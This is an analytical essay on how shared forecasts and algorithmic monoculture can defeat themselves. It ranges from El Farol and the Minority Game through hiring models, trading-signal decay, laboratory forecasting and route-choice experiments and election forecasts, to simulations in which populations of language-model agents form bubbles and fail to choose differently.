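Some choices turn out badly when most people make them. *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994) uses the example of El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go without consulting one another, knowing only how many people came in past weeks. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 come, so each person goes if she expects fewer than 60 and stays home if she expects more.

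No forecast can be right if everyone believes it. If all 100 people expect an attendance of 30, they all go, and if they all expect 90, nobody does. The response jumps at 60, as the flood town's did at 50%. Past attendance doesn't point to one obvious forecast either. In Arthur's example, the latest figure is 35. Someone who expects a repeat of last week would forecast 35 and go, while someone who has noticed a five-week cycle would forecast 76 and stay at home.

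Arthur simulated the bar. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and gave each person a few at random. Every week, each person acted on whichever of their rules had been most accurate so far. Average attendance always converged to 60. Although people kept switching rules, on average 60% of the rules in use forecast an attendance below 60 and 40% forecast one above it. Regular cycles didn't last, because people whose rules detected them changed their plans, which broke the cycles.

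The proportions corrected themselves because people disagreed. If 70 of the 100 people used rules that forecast a crowd, only 30 would go, so rules that forecast about 30 would become more accurate and more people would use them. Arthur noted that if every rule could only give forecasts below 60, all 100 people would go every week. He left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules, but his set-up implies the answer. Everyone would see the same record, find the same rule most accurate and make the same choice, so the bar would be either full or empty every Thursday. Better rules would not prevent this if everyone still shared them.

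In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur credits Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang with turning the problem into the Minority Game in 1997. Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), who have also had AI agents play the game, describe its rules in *Crowded at the Frontier*. An odd number of players choose between two sides at the same time. Those on the less popular side get +1 and the rest get −1. Everyone can see which side won in each of the last few rounds, but not what anyone is choosing now.

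The usual benchmark is a game in which everyone flips a coin. With 101 players, at most 50 can win a round, and coin-flipping produces about 46.5 winners on average. Players who use the record well can beat that average by dividing more evenly. But Chong and colleagues cite a result by Challet, Marsili and Ottino that players with too little information can form crowds that coordinate worse than coin-flippers.

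Even a small group of players wins much less often when its members act alike. When all 101 players flip coins, each wins 46% of the time. If five of them instead follow the same forecast, those five win only about 30% of the time, because their votes often tip their side into the losing majority. If 21 players follow it, they win about 1% of the time. These figures assume that the forecast contains no information about the other players. If the others were predictable, a few followers could benefit from a good forecast, but as more players followed it, they would eventually turn their chosen side into the majority.

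Crowding has a worse result in the Minority Game than in a stock market, where a crowd of informed buyers at least makes the price accurate. When players in the game crowd onto the side forecast to be the minority, they make the forecast false and produce nothing useful to anyone beyond that round.

### A better algorithm can make hiring worse

Sharing a forecast can do damage even when nobody's reaction changes the facts and no price moves. When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, the result is called algorithmic monoculture. People usually compare it to planting a single crop, which does well until one disease destroys all of it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that it can lower the average quality of decisions even without such a shock.

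In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates, either with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that both firms can use. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the evaluators make separate mistakes.

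Suppose there are three candidates, worth 10, 5 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. The evaluators and the algorithm both follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy ranking that Kleinberg and Raghavan discuss. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. If that factor is 0.5 for the evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, an evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60% of the time. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

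| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 6.18, although both would have got 6.21 by keeping their evaluators. When the algorithm underrates the best candidate, it does so for both firms. With separate evaluators, the second firm has a fair chance of spotting someone the first missed.

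Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, however accurate two competing firms' evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will choose and that will leave both worse off. The first condition is that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better on average than the second candidate on that list. A committee with two posts to fill would then do better to rank the remaining candidates afresh after its first hire than to take the second name on its original list. The second condition is that the firm that hires second does better on average when the first firm's ranking is less accurate.

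The theorem doesn't imply that the harm is large or common. In the three-candidate example, the loss is about 0.5% and occurs only if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first between roughly 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. If the algorithm were less accurate, only one firm would use it, and if it were more accurate, both firms would be better off sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves the question open for other models.

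Averages can also hide harm to particular people. When firms evaluate candidates separately, one may hire a candidate whom another wrongly rejects, but if they share an algorithm that underrates her, every firm may reject her. Kleinberg and Raghavan call this a significant concern in its own right. Their result implies that better hiring overall won't necessarily make up for this harm, because overall hiring may also get worse.

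### How long a trading signal lasts

If competition wears away the profit from a forecast, the practical question for a fund is how quickly. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, model the half-life of a trading signal, the time it takes for its excess return to fall by half. Their formula is

half-life = ln 2/(θ + δ),

where θ is the monthly rate at which the excess return would shrink without AI, and δ is the extra decay from AI trading. They set θ to 0.012, based on McLean and Pontiff's measurements of returns after researchers publish a predictor. With δ at zero, the half-life is about 58 months. With AI in use at 70% of institutions, they put it at 18 months, which requires a δ of about 0.0265. A signal that starts with an excess return of 6% a year would then earn about 0.6% after 58 months, instead of 3%.

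Meng and Chen present the 18-month half-life as an implication of their model, but their list of parameters includes it as an input, described as the half-life of new signals in 2020–2024, and they calculate δ from it. The model would have fitted 30 months equally well with a smaller δ, so the 18-month figure is not a measurement of what AI has done.

The empirical part of Meng and Chen's paper consists of calibrated simulations. They report that institutions' portfolios became 42% more alike between 2013 and 2024, but they generated those portfolios by computer to match statistical properties of real filings that cover 99.5 million holdings. They also simulated the hedge-fund returns in which the advantage of AI funds shrinks. They acknowledge that they have not shown that AI adoption causes signals to decay.

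The formula for δ also has problems. Meng and Chen make δ proportional to the number of institutions, the adoption share φ, how aggressively AI funds trade, and the correlation ρ between their signals. They then divide by price impact, which is how far each order moves the price. This seems to be the wrong way round, because a larger price impact should close a gap between price and value faster. The role of ρ is also doubtful. If ρ were zero, δ would be zero too, and any number of AI funds could buy an undervalued share without shortening the opportunity. But in Meng and Chen's own description of trading, funds with independent errors still all buy when the signal is good, and the errors mostly cancel out. Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests that this buying would close the gap.

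The formula also conflicts with Meng and Chen's claim that each additional AI fund shortens the life of signals at an increasing rate. If price impact is constant, raising φ from 0 to 35% cuts the half-life from 58 months to 27, while raising it from 35% to 70% cuts only about 9 more months.

In Meng and Chen's model, AI funds also retrain on returns that their own trades have already reduced, so they estimate a weaker signal. At the calibrated values, the estimate is about 31% of what it would be without AI trading. Meng and Chen treat this as a loss of information, but the lower estimate may be more useful to a fund deciding whether to trade, since it reflects the return still available. New opportunities also keep appearing in their model. They expect signals with a lasting cause, such as year-end selling for tax reasons, to persist longer than signals that depend on mistakes people can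 correct.

Meng and Chen give three reasons why funds may not avoid crowding by looking for signals that nobody else uses: most funds have access to the same data, managers feel safer using their peers' methods, and competitors can copy a new signal within days. This argument is plausible for prices and news, which every fund can buy, but weaker for information that a fund collects itself and keeps private. Meng and Chen accept that excess returns may persist in private markets, emerging economies and strategies that need deep knowledge of particular institutions.

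## Experiments with people who act on forecasts

The models so far had to assume how people make forecasts and react to them. In a laboratory, researchers can set the response function, pay people to forecast, and see whether the participants find the fixed point.

### Markets made of forecasts

In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2009), 78 people in Amsterdam, mostly students, forecast a price for 50 rounds in 13 groups of six. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not anyone else's forecasts or the formula that turned the group's average forecast, plus a small random shock, into the next price. Six groups had negative feedback, as when farmers who expect a high price for pork raise more pigs and so push the price down. The other seven had positive feedback, as when investors who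 expect a share to rise buy it and so push its price up.

The correct forecast was 60 in both kinds of market. For every point the average forecast was above 60, the price was about 0.95 points below 60 under negative feedback and about 0.95 points above 60 under positive feedback. An average forecast of 70 therefore gave prices of about 50.5 and 69.5, respectively.

Under negative feedback, the price jumped around at first and then stayed close to 60, in most groups well before the tenth round. Under positive feedback, people agreed almost at once, but on the wrong price. *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity* (Hommes, 2013) gives the example of a group that settled on about 30 within three rounds, after which the price drifted slowly above and below 60. *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), an earlier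 account of the experiment, reported that most members of a typical group were forecasting within 5% of the price by round 4 under positive feedback, but only by round 8 under negative feedback.

The size of the errors explains the difference. A group that forecasts 70 under negative, or self-defeating, feedback misses by almost 20 points, earns little or nothing that round, and has to reconsider its forecast. Under positive, or self-fulfilling, feedback, the same group misses by only half a point and earns nearly the full half euro, so its members have little reason to change their forecasts.

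This is evidence against Morgenstern's "doom". Participants did not know the response function, and their forecasts pushed the price in the opposite direction, yet they still found the one forecast that would come true. The experiment differs somewhat from the case he had in mind, because nobody published a forecast and each participant controlled only a sixth of the average.

Members of a group also made similar mistakes without communicating. Heemeijer and colleagues split each group's squared error into disagreement among members and error they all shared, and the shared part averaged more than 60% in both kinds of market. Under negative feedback, much of it was probably the random shock, which nobody could foresee. Under positive feedback, six people looking at the same price chart can behave much like six copies of one model. Hommes attributes the swings in these markets to people extrapolating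 recent trends. That rule works well while others are using it too, so more people adopt it and the swings get larger.

### Stronger feedback

A strength of 0.95 is just below 1, the point above which forecasts that repeat the last price no longer settle. Bao and Duffy (2016), in *Adaptive versus eductive learning*, tested negative feedback with strengths below and above 1. They told 176 participants that the price would equal 60 minus the strength times the average forecast, plus a small shock. The strength ranged from 0.5 to 4. Some participants forecast in groups of three. Others forecast alone, so their own forecast determined the price, which is close to the position of a forecaster who publishes a prediction that people act on.

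| Strength of feedback | Correct forecast | Average rounds to settle, one forecaster | Average rounds to settle, three forecasters | Average earnings in groups of three (maximum €25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 4.4 | 2.1 | €23.70 |
| 0.9 | 31.6 | 8.2 | 7.1 | €22.60 |
| 2 | 20 | 8.8 | 17.3 | €16.70 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.5 | 40.3 | €12.60 |

People who forecast alone coped with every strength of negative feedback. At a strength of 4, 12 of the 14 settled within five rounds. They could solve for the correct forecast or find it by trial and error, as the 1954 theorem suggested they might. So strong negative feedback alone doesn't prevent a forecaster who knows the response function from finding the correct forecast.

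Groups found strong feedback much harder, because each member also had to guess what the other two would do. At a strength of 0.5, reasoning alone helps. Ignoring the shock, the price can't exceed 60, so nobody sensible forecasts more than 60. The price therefore can't fall below 30, so nobody forecasts less than 30. The price then can't exceed 45, and so on until only 40 is left. At a strength of 2, the second step shows only that the price can't fall below −60, which doesn't rule out any more forecasts.

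Bao and Duffy conclude that prices eventually converged at all feedback strengths, but this overstates the result for the strongest feedback. They counted a market as settled once its average forecast came within 3 of the correct one and stayed there until round 50. A group that settled in round 40 had only ten more rounds in which its forecast could move away again. One of the 11 groups at a strength of 2 never settled.

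People in real markets rarely know the formula. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (2003), Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues didn't even tell their 108 participants that forecasts affected the price. Groups of six faced negative feedback with a strength of 0.87, 1.96 or 7.75 near the correct price. The average price was close to correct at all three strengths, but prices varied more with the strongest feedback than with the weakest. The random shocks alone would have given the price a variance of 0.25. In the last 25 rounds, the variance was about 0.3 in every group with the weakest feedback and between 0.66 and 3.32 in groups with the strongest. Participants with the weakest feedback earned 90% of what they would have earned by always giving the correct forecast, and those with the strongest earned 49%.

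Those swings had almost no regular pattern that a more skilled participant could have exploited. Under strong negative feedback, forecasts were therefore right on average but badly wrong in individual rounds.

### Choosing between two roads

Traffic has negative feedback too, and drivers have to choose a road as well as predict how busy it will be. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) ran 12 sessions in which 18 people, mostly law and economics students in Bonn, chose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip on the main road took 6 units of time plus 2 for each driver on it, and a trip on the side road took 12 units plus 3 for each driver on it. With 12 drivers on the main road and 6 on the side road, every trip takes 30 units and nobody gains by switching alone.

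Drivers in every session learned how long their own trip had taken, and in half the sessions they also learned the time on the road they had not taken. On average, almost exactly six drivers took the side road in both versions, but the number kept fluctuating until the end. Its standard deviation was 1.78 when drivers saw only their own time and 1.67 when they saw both. The extra information made the swings a little smaller, perhaps because drivers no longer had to try the other road to find out how busy it was. By a calculation from these figures, the swings lengthened the average trip from 30 units to 30.9 when drivers saw only their own time and to 30.8 when they saw both.

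The swings stayed small partly because people reacted differently to the same experience. Selten and colleagues classed 44% of drivers as "direct" responders, who tended to switch roads after a bad trip, and 14% as "contrary" responders, who tended to switch after a good one because they expected others to crowd in. The rest showed no strong tendency. If all 18 drivers had taken whichever road was quicker last time, they would have moved back and forth together, and each trip would have taken 42 units when they were all on the main road and 66 when they were all on the side road. An app that gave everyone the same advice based on the last trip would have caused the same swings.

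Drivers who switched routes more often tended to earn less. In a later route-choice experiment, Meneguzzer (2019, *Contrarians do better*) found that people who acted against the traffic information did better than those who followed it. As in the Minority Game, this strategy can work only while a minority uses it.

Accurate information about conditions can also make everyone's average journey longer. Imagine a coast road that takes 30 minutes in fog, however many drivers use it. On clear days, it takes 30 minutes multiplied by the share of drivers who choose it. An inland road always takes 20 minutes, plus another 20 multiplied by the share of drivers on that road. Fog covers the coast on half of all days. If drivers can't tell in advance, 71% of them take the coast road and the average trip is 25.7 minutes. If a reliable forecast tells them, 80% take it on clear days and 50% on foggy days,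 and the average trip rises to 27 minutes. Drivers are worse off even though the forecast is always right, because each makes a sensible choice but ignores the delay it causes others.

*Pre-trip information and route-choice decisions with stochastic travel conditions*, a 2014 laboratory study, tested this kind of theory. When people in its two-route experiment received information about conditions on each road before choosing, travel costs rose. Selten's drivers, by contrast, learned about past trips on roads whose capacity never changed. Whether information helps seems to depend on what it is about and on how crowded each road gets when people act on it, so neither experiment supports a general rule.

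Few experiments have varied the adoption share directly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Study of Day-to-Day Route-Choice Behavior*, did so on a three-route network, giving full information about the network to a different proportion of participants in each of five sets of experiments. Traffic fluctuated throughout, though it tended towards the equilibrium at which nobody gains by switching routes. They looked for the adoption share at which the network performed best and singled out 75%. Results from one network are not enough to establish the best share for others, where the roads and the information would differ.

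### Election forecasts

An election forecast may change how many people vote as well as whom they vote for. Its wording matters because the same forecast can make a race sound close when stated as a vote share but safe when stated as a chance of winning. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) points out in the blog post *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* that a forecast of 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, is equivalent to an 84% chance of winning.

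Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 members of an American survey panel forecasts of an imaginary Senate race. Each person saw a candidate's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. People shown a forecast of 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5%, while those shown the equivalent 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%, which would be a landslide. People who saw the chance of winning were also more certain who would win, by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of those who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% confused the two numbers and gave nearly the same figure as her share of the vote.

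About 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw. Westwood and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which voting cost money. They put 1,171 people into teams for five rounds. Each vote cost $1, and the researchers told participants that voting made their team more likely to win. Each person gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, everyone saw a forecast with randomly drawn numbers.

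People voted less when the forecast was more lopsided. A chance of winning 20 percentage points from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1), and one 40 points from 50% lowered it by 6.9 (3.6 to 10.2). The predicted vote share had no detectable effect. Its estimated effect per percentage point was nearly as large as that of the chance of winning, but very imprecise. Predicted vote shares stayed between 40% and 60%, while chances of winning ranged much more widely. Forecasts may therefore reduce voting mostly because expressing them as a chance of winning turns small leads into large numbers.

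A forecast that lowers turnout defeats itself only if it keeps more of the leader's supporters at home than her opponents', and Westwood and colleagues found no evidence of such a difference in the game. For example, a candidate might be on course to win 52% to 48% on a turnout of 60%, with a published forecast giving her an 88% chance. If the effect in the game carried over in full, everyone who saw the forecast would be 6.5 percentage points less likely to vote. She would still get 52% if both sides saw it equally, 51.3% if half her supporters and a quarter of her opponents saw it, and a losing 49.1% if all her supporters and none of her opponents saw it. Westwood and colleagues argue that exposure was uneven in 2016, because the American websites and television channels that featured these forecasts had mostly left-leaning audiences.

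The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the survey showed people to be underconfident. The responses support this, since people who saw an 87% chance of the candidate winning rated her chances at only 69.9% on average. But the same people expected her to win by a landslide, and it is not clear which of these beliefs keeps voters at home.

Oleg Urminsky raised a different objection. He and Lucy Shen had also found that forecasts stated as chances of winning make people's beliefs more extreme, but in four studies with 854 people in total, they found no significant effect on intentions to vote. Urminsky added that the format distorts beliefs less in close races, where a few abstentions could matter, than in one-sided ones. One of the researchers behind the voting game replied that stated intentions are not very informative when nearly everyone says they will vote. Gelman accepted the evidence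 on beliefs but considered the null result on voting too noisy to be conclusive. He was generally sceptical that such a small intervention could have large effects on behaviour, and said he didn't know whether it could swing an election.

Evidence from real elections suggests that information about the likely winner can affect turnout, but it doesn't show how large the effect of a forecast is. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. An exit poll leaves far less doubt than a forecast, so a forecast probably has a smaller effect. They also describe field experiments in which phone calls about a close race raised turnout among the people reached, while postcards with such a message had no detectable effect. Voters probably pay less attention to a forecast they see in the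 news than players do to one on their screen.

### Stakes, scale and time

Random assignment makes these experiments good at identifying causes. Heemeijer's markets were designed to differ only in the direction of feedback, and in the voting game chance alone decided who saw a lopsided forecast. It is harder to infer how large the effects would be in settings with more money, people and time.

The stakes were small. Each unit of delay cost Selten's drivers 0.015 Deutschmarks, so a trip ten units longer than usual cost them only 0.15 Deutschmarks more. People with more to lose might think harder, which would help them find the correct forecast. In a real asset market they might also trade with borrowed money, which none of these designs allowed.

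Small groups exaggerate some errors and may conceal others. In a Heemeijer market, one person who mistyped a forecast by 60 points moved the price by 9.5, and Heemeijer and colleagues report that individual mistakes disrupted some of the positive-feedback markets. With 10,000 forecasters, the same mistake would barely affect the price, but an error they all took from the same source would affect it as much as in a small group. Testing this with people would require very large sessions, and some researchers now use language models as participants instead.

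Selten's participants made 200 trips in about an hour and a half. A commuter needs most of a year to make that many, which is long enough to move house, change working hours or stop trusting the app, so records from routing apps are better for studying these slow changes. The trust model in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) can't replace such records, because its agents are simulated and update their trust by a fixed formula.

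People may keep trusting forecasts after a conspicuous failure. Many people thought that forecasters had got the 2016 American presidential election wrong. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives, because its model had misread partial vote counts. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on a betting market then also rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. The timing suggests that traders were still acting on the forecast two years after the 2016 election, although they may also have been reacting to the same partial counts.

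## Simulations with populations of AI agents

A researcher who uses language models as participants can set the adoption share φ exactly, run the same market fifty times, and read the reasons each agent wrote before acting. Nobody can do this on a real exchange, and doing it with human participants would be expensive.

### Forecasting markets without people

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated Heemeijer's price-forecasting experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. Six copies of one model forecast a price for 50 rounds, with the same price formulas as in the Amsterdam sessions. Under negative feedback, GPT-4 settled near the correct price of 60 within 10 to 15 rounds, slightly slower than people, and GPT-3.5 took about 25. Under positive feedback, GPT-4 quickly settled on a price slightly too high, while GPT-3.5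 went through long swings. As with people, self-defeating forecasts converged to their fixed point more reliably than self-fulfilling ones.

GPT-4 agents converged when each could reread three or five of its own earlier answers, but not when it could reread only one, although it had the full price history in every case. Copies of the same model varied less in their forecasting rules than people did. In one GPT-3.5 bubble, the price stopped rising when an agent cut its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the rise to continue. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the model's output, so the agents' written reasons don't always explain why a simulated bubble bursts.

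In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 language models in a market that encourages speculation. Each market had six copies of one model as traders. To get each round's price, the researchers added a dividend of 3 to the average forecast of the next price and divided by 1.05. A share that pays 3 a round when the interest rate is 5% is worth 60, and the agents had enough information to work this out. But if all six forecast 200, the price is 193. In an earlier experiment with people, five of six groups pushed the price above 300 for at least three rounds. Four of the models formed bubbles of this size in every run, one did so in 40% of runs, and ten never did. Three of those ten kept the price at or very near 60.

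The researchers then put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six had formed bubbles in markets made up of their own copies, yet about half the mixed runs produced a bubble. The other models must have raised their forecasts too, because the price went well above 660. It could not have passed about that level if the two models that had held the price near 60 had kept forecasting 60.

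Saxena and colleagues placed one copy of Google's Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B, a model that always formed bubbles. Gemini began by forecasting 60, but this earned less than it could have, so it switched to predicting the others' forecasts. It earned 536 points a round, against 388 for the Qwen agents, and made the swings larger. In the same position, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini moved to trend-following more cautiously, earning only 320 points but dampening the swings. A regulator that tested each model only among its own copies would have learned little about either effect.

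### Copies that fail to diverge

On a congested road or in the Minority Game, agents gain by doing different things. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability of 301 people and 16 language models to choose differently, using very simple tasks such as naming a city or a colour. It gave one group of participants no further aim, rewarded a second for matching a partner's answer, and rewarded a third for giving a different one. Each model answered every question 50 times.

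| Instruction | Two people agree | Two copies of a model agree | Two different models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match your partner | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from your partner | 4% | 27% | 8% |

In the third group, the models' written reasoning fit the task and was mostly about picking something obscure, but copies of a model often picked the same obscure thing. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, made the same choice as its copies 93% of the time when it was supposed to differ. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so only 11% and 12% of the time. Telling the models that they faced an exact copy of themselves lowered agreement by two percentage points.

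Randomness helped more. When Ballestero and colleagues asked 14 of the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, agreement between copies of the same model fell from 26% to 12%, and agreement between different models fell to 3%. The models were still poor at choosing randomly, since two copies of ordinary software drawing from the same list of 100 would have agreed 1% of the time. Raising the "temperature", a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, but agents that were trying to match did worse.

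Newer models may do better. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in single-round games against copies of themselves, with no communication, and compared their scores with a Nash equilibrium. In games that rewarded different choices, several small open models came close to the worst possible result. The two most advanced models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all types of game. Two copies with identical inputs can't reliably choose differently, so these high scores probably depended on labeling one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2. Many trading agents that use the same model may have no such labels to help them choose differently.

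### Agents at a crowded bar

Two teams have put language models into versions of the El Farol bar problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) let 20 copies of GPT-4o walk around a grid with a bar in the middle and talk to agents nearby. The bar became uncomfortable once 12 agents were inside, and in ten runs attendance tended to settle slightly above that level. At each step, 76.5% of the agents inside chose to stay when the bar was not crowded, compared with 42.4% when it was. One agent repeatedly left to make room for the others. The prompt gave the agents no goal or score, so the slight overcrowding doesn't mean they failed.

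Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, gave agents a goal. In each round of their main comparison, four agents decided whether to request a unit from a system that could supply two. An agent scored +1 if it made a request and the system was not overloaded, or if it made no request and the system was overloaded. Otherwise it scored −1. Larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents that each flipped a coin would have overloaded it in 31.25%.

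The coin-flip benchmark is demanding because it benefits the system rather than the individual agent. If exactly two agents make requests, the two that hold back lose, so an agent that wants points should make requests more than half the time. A calculation from the payoff rule shows that, in the equilibrium where all four players use the same probability, self-interested players would each make a request 65% of the time and overload the system in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as self-interested players would, and only the larger models did clearly worse.

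Even that difference may not be due to model size. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs also varied the agents' assigned personalities and the method of adding randomness. Personality had a large effect. In larger-model games with three agents and one unit, cautious agents overloaded the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%. Agents told to be contrarian overloaded it in 70%, because they were all contrarian in the same way.

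*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language models sharing a network tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and did not present the game as zero-sum.

### A strong model in a crowd of weaker ones

Chong and colleagues ran the Minority Game with 11 players, again scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and varied how many of them used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model from the same family. Each agent saw which side had won the last three rounds, along with its own record, but not which models the others used.

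The researchers first worked out what to expect. Suppose that, after some sequence of results, weak agents lean towards side A, each choosing it with probability ½ + ε. The larger ε is, the more predictable the crowd. A strong agent detects the lean and picks side B with probability q. If a vote for A counts as +1 and a vote for B as −1, a weak agent's average vote is (½ + ε) − (½ − ε) = 2ε. A strong agent's is (1 − q) − q = −(2q − 1). When a fraction φ of the agents are strong, the average vote is therefore

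2ε(1 − φ) − (2q − 1)φ.

While this is positive, most agents are on A, and strong agents profit by choosing B. It reaches zero at the adoption threshold

φ* = 2ε/(2ε + 2q − 1).

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8, or 25%. The table shows the expected votes of 100 agents in this case.

| Strong agents | Votes for A (weak + strong) | Votes for B (weak + strong) | Winning side |
|---|---|---|---|
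| 10 | 54 + 2 = 56 | 36 + 8 = 44 | B |
| 25 | 45 + 5 = 50 | 30 + 20 = 50 | Neither |
| 40 | 36 + 8 = 44 | 24 + 32 = 56 | A |

With 40 strong agents, each still reads the weak crowd correctly 80% of the time but usually loses by acting on that reading. A more reliable model reaches this point with fewer strong agents, and if q were 1, the threshold would be about 17%.

Past φ*, the outcome depends on whether strong agents allow for one another. If they don't, they herd, and in a large population with these values their average advantage over weak agents switches from +0.8 points a round to −0.8. Strong agents that do allow for one another can share the winning side. Of the 40 strong agents, about 26 could join the 24 weak ones on B without making it the majority, while the other 14 lost on A. Strong agents would then average +0.3 and weak agents −0.2, an advantage of 0.5. In general, the advantage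 with perfect sharing is 2ε/φ, which shrinks as more agents adopt the model but never becomes negative. It no longer depends on q, so a better model would not increase it.

Chong and colleagues estimated ε at 0.039 and q at 0.737 from games with at most one strong agent. These values put the threshold at 14%. They then compared the measured advantage with the predictions for 11 players.

| Strong agents | Measured advantage | Predicted if they herd | Predicted if they share | Predicted if they follow a common rule that ignores the crowd |
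|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.01 |
| 2 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| 3 | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.21 | −0.11 |
| 6 | −0.33 | −0.30 | +0.36 | −0.28 |

The measured advantage disappeared at a share of about 13%, close to the prediction. This supports the prediction only weakly, because the threshold could have been anywhere from 7% to 25%. The results for two or more strong agents fit herding much better than sharing.

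Even the single strong agent lost 0.13 points a round, while the weak agents lost 0.25 each. Eleven players who flipped coins would also lose about 0.25 each, by a calculation from the rules, so the weak agents played no better than chance. Eleven strong agents lost 0.40 each, more than they would have lost by ignoring the history and flipping coins.

The last column of the table casts doubt on the claim that the strong model detected the crowd's lean. If its copies merely shared a habit unrelated to the weak agents' choices, such as choosing A after a certain sequence of wins, six of them would still form a majority by themselves and lose. A shared habit fits the loss at six agents nearly as well as herding does. The two predictions differ most for a single strong agent, where the measured +0.11 fits herding better but has a standard error of 0.13. Strong agents chose against the crowd's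 lean 54% of the time, between the 60% expected from herding and the 50% expected from an unrelated habit.

Strong agents may lose because they act alike, but an attempt to make them less alike did not restore their advantage. Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number each round, to use or ignore. The correlation between strong agents' choices fell from 0.24 to 0.01 when there were two of them and from 0.25 to 0.09 when there were six, but hardly changed when there were three. The strong agents' advantage was −0.04 when there was one of them, −0.04 with two, +0.03 with three and −0.24 with six.

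The theory suggests that one reason is that agents must randomise more as their model becomes more popular. With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, each strong agent would have to replace its choice with a coin flip half the time at an adoption share of 40%, and 92% of the time at 80%. An agent that flips coins when few others use the model just loses its advantage. The agents also made little use of the numbers they received. Strong agents' choices matched the obvious rule (A for a number below one half, B otherwise) in 58% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The weak agents received numbers too, so the crowd's behaviour changed at the same time.

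These results come from one pair of models and one prompt, with one to three runs for each combination. The loss of 0.24 is based on a single run. The experiment also does not show that the strong agents' capability caused their loss, because six copies of a mediocre model might lose in the same way. Chong and colleagues suggest testing this.

### Errors that don't average out

People often combine several forecasts in the hope that their errors will cancel. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard result to show how far this can work. Suppose that N agents make errors with variance σ² and that every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the total error is the sum of N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average error:

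(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second, ρσ², which is the variance floor. For example, suppose each agent's estimate of a share's value is typically off by $10 and ρ is 0.5. The average of ten estimates is then typically off by $7.40, and the average of a million by $7.07. If the errors were independent, the average of ten estimates would typically be off by only $3.20.

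The same result can be stated as an effective number of independent agents. The average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for n gives

N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Ten agents with a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent agents, and adding more agents at the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 1/ρ, which is 2.

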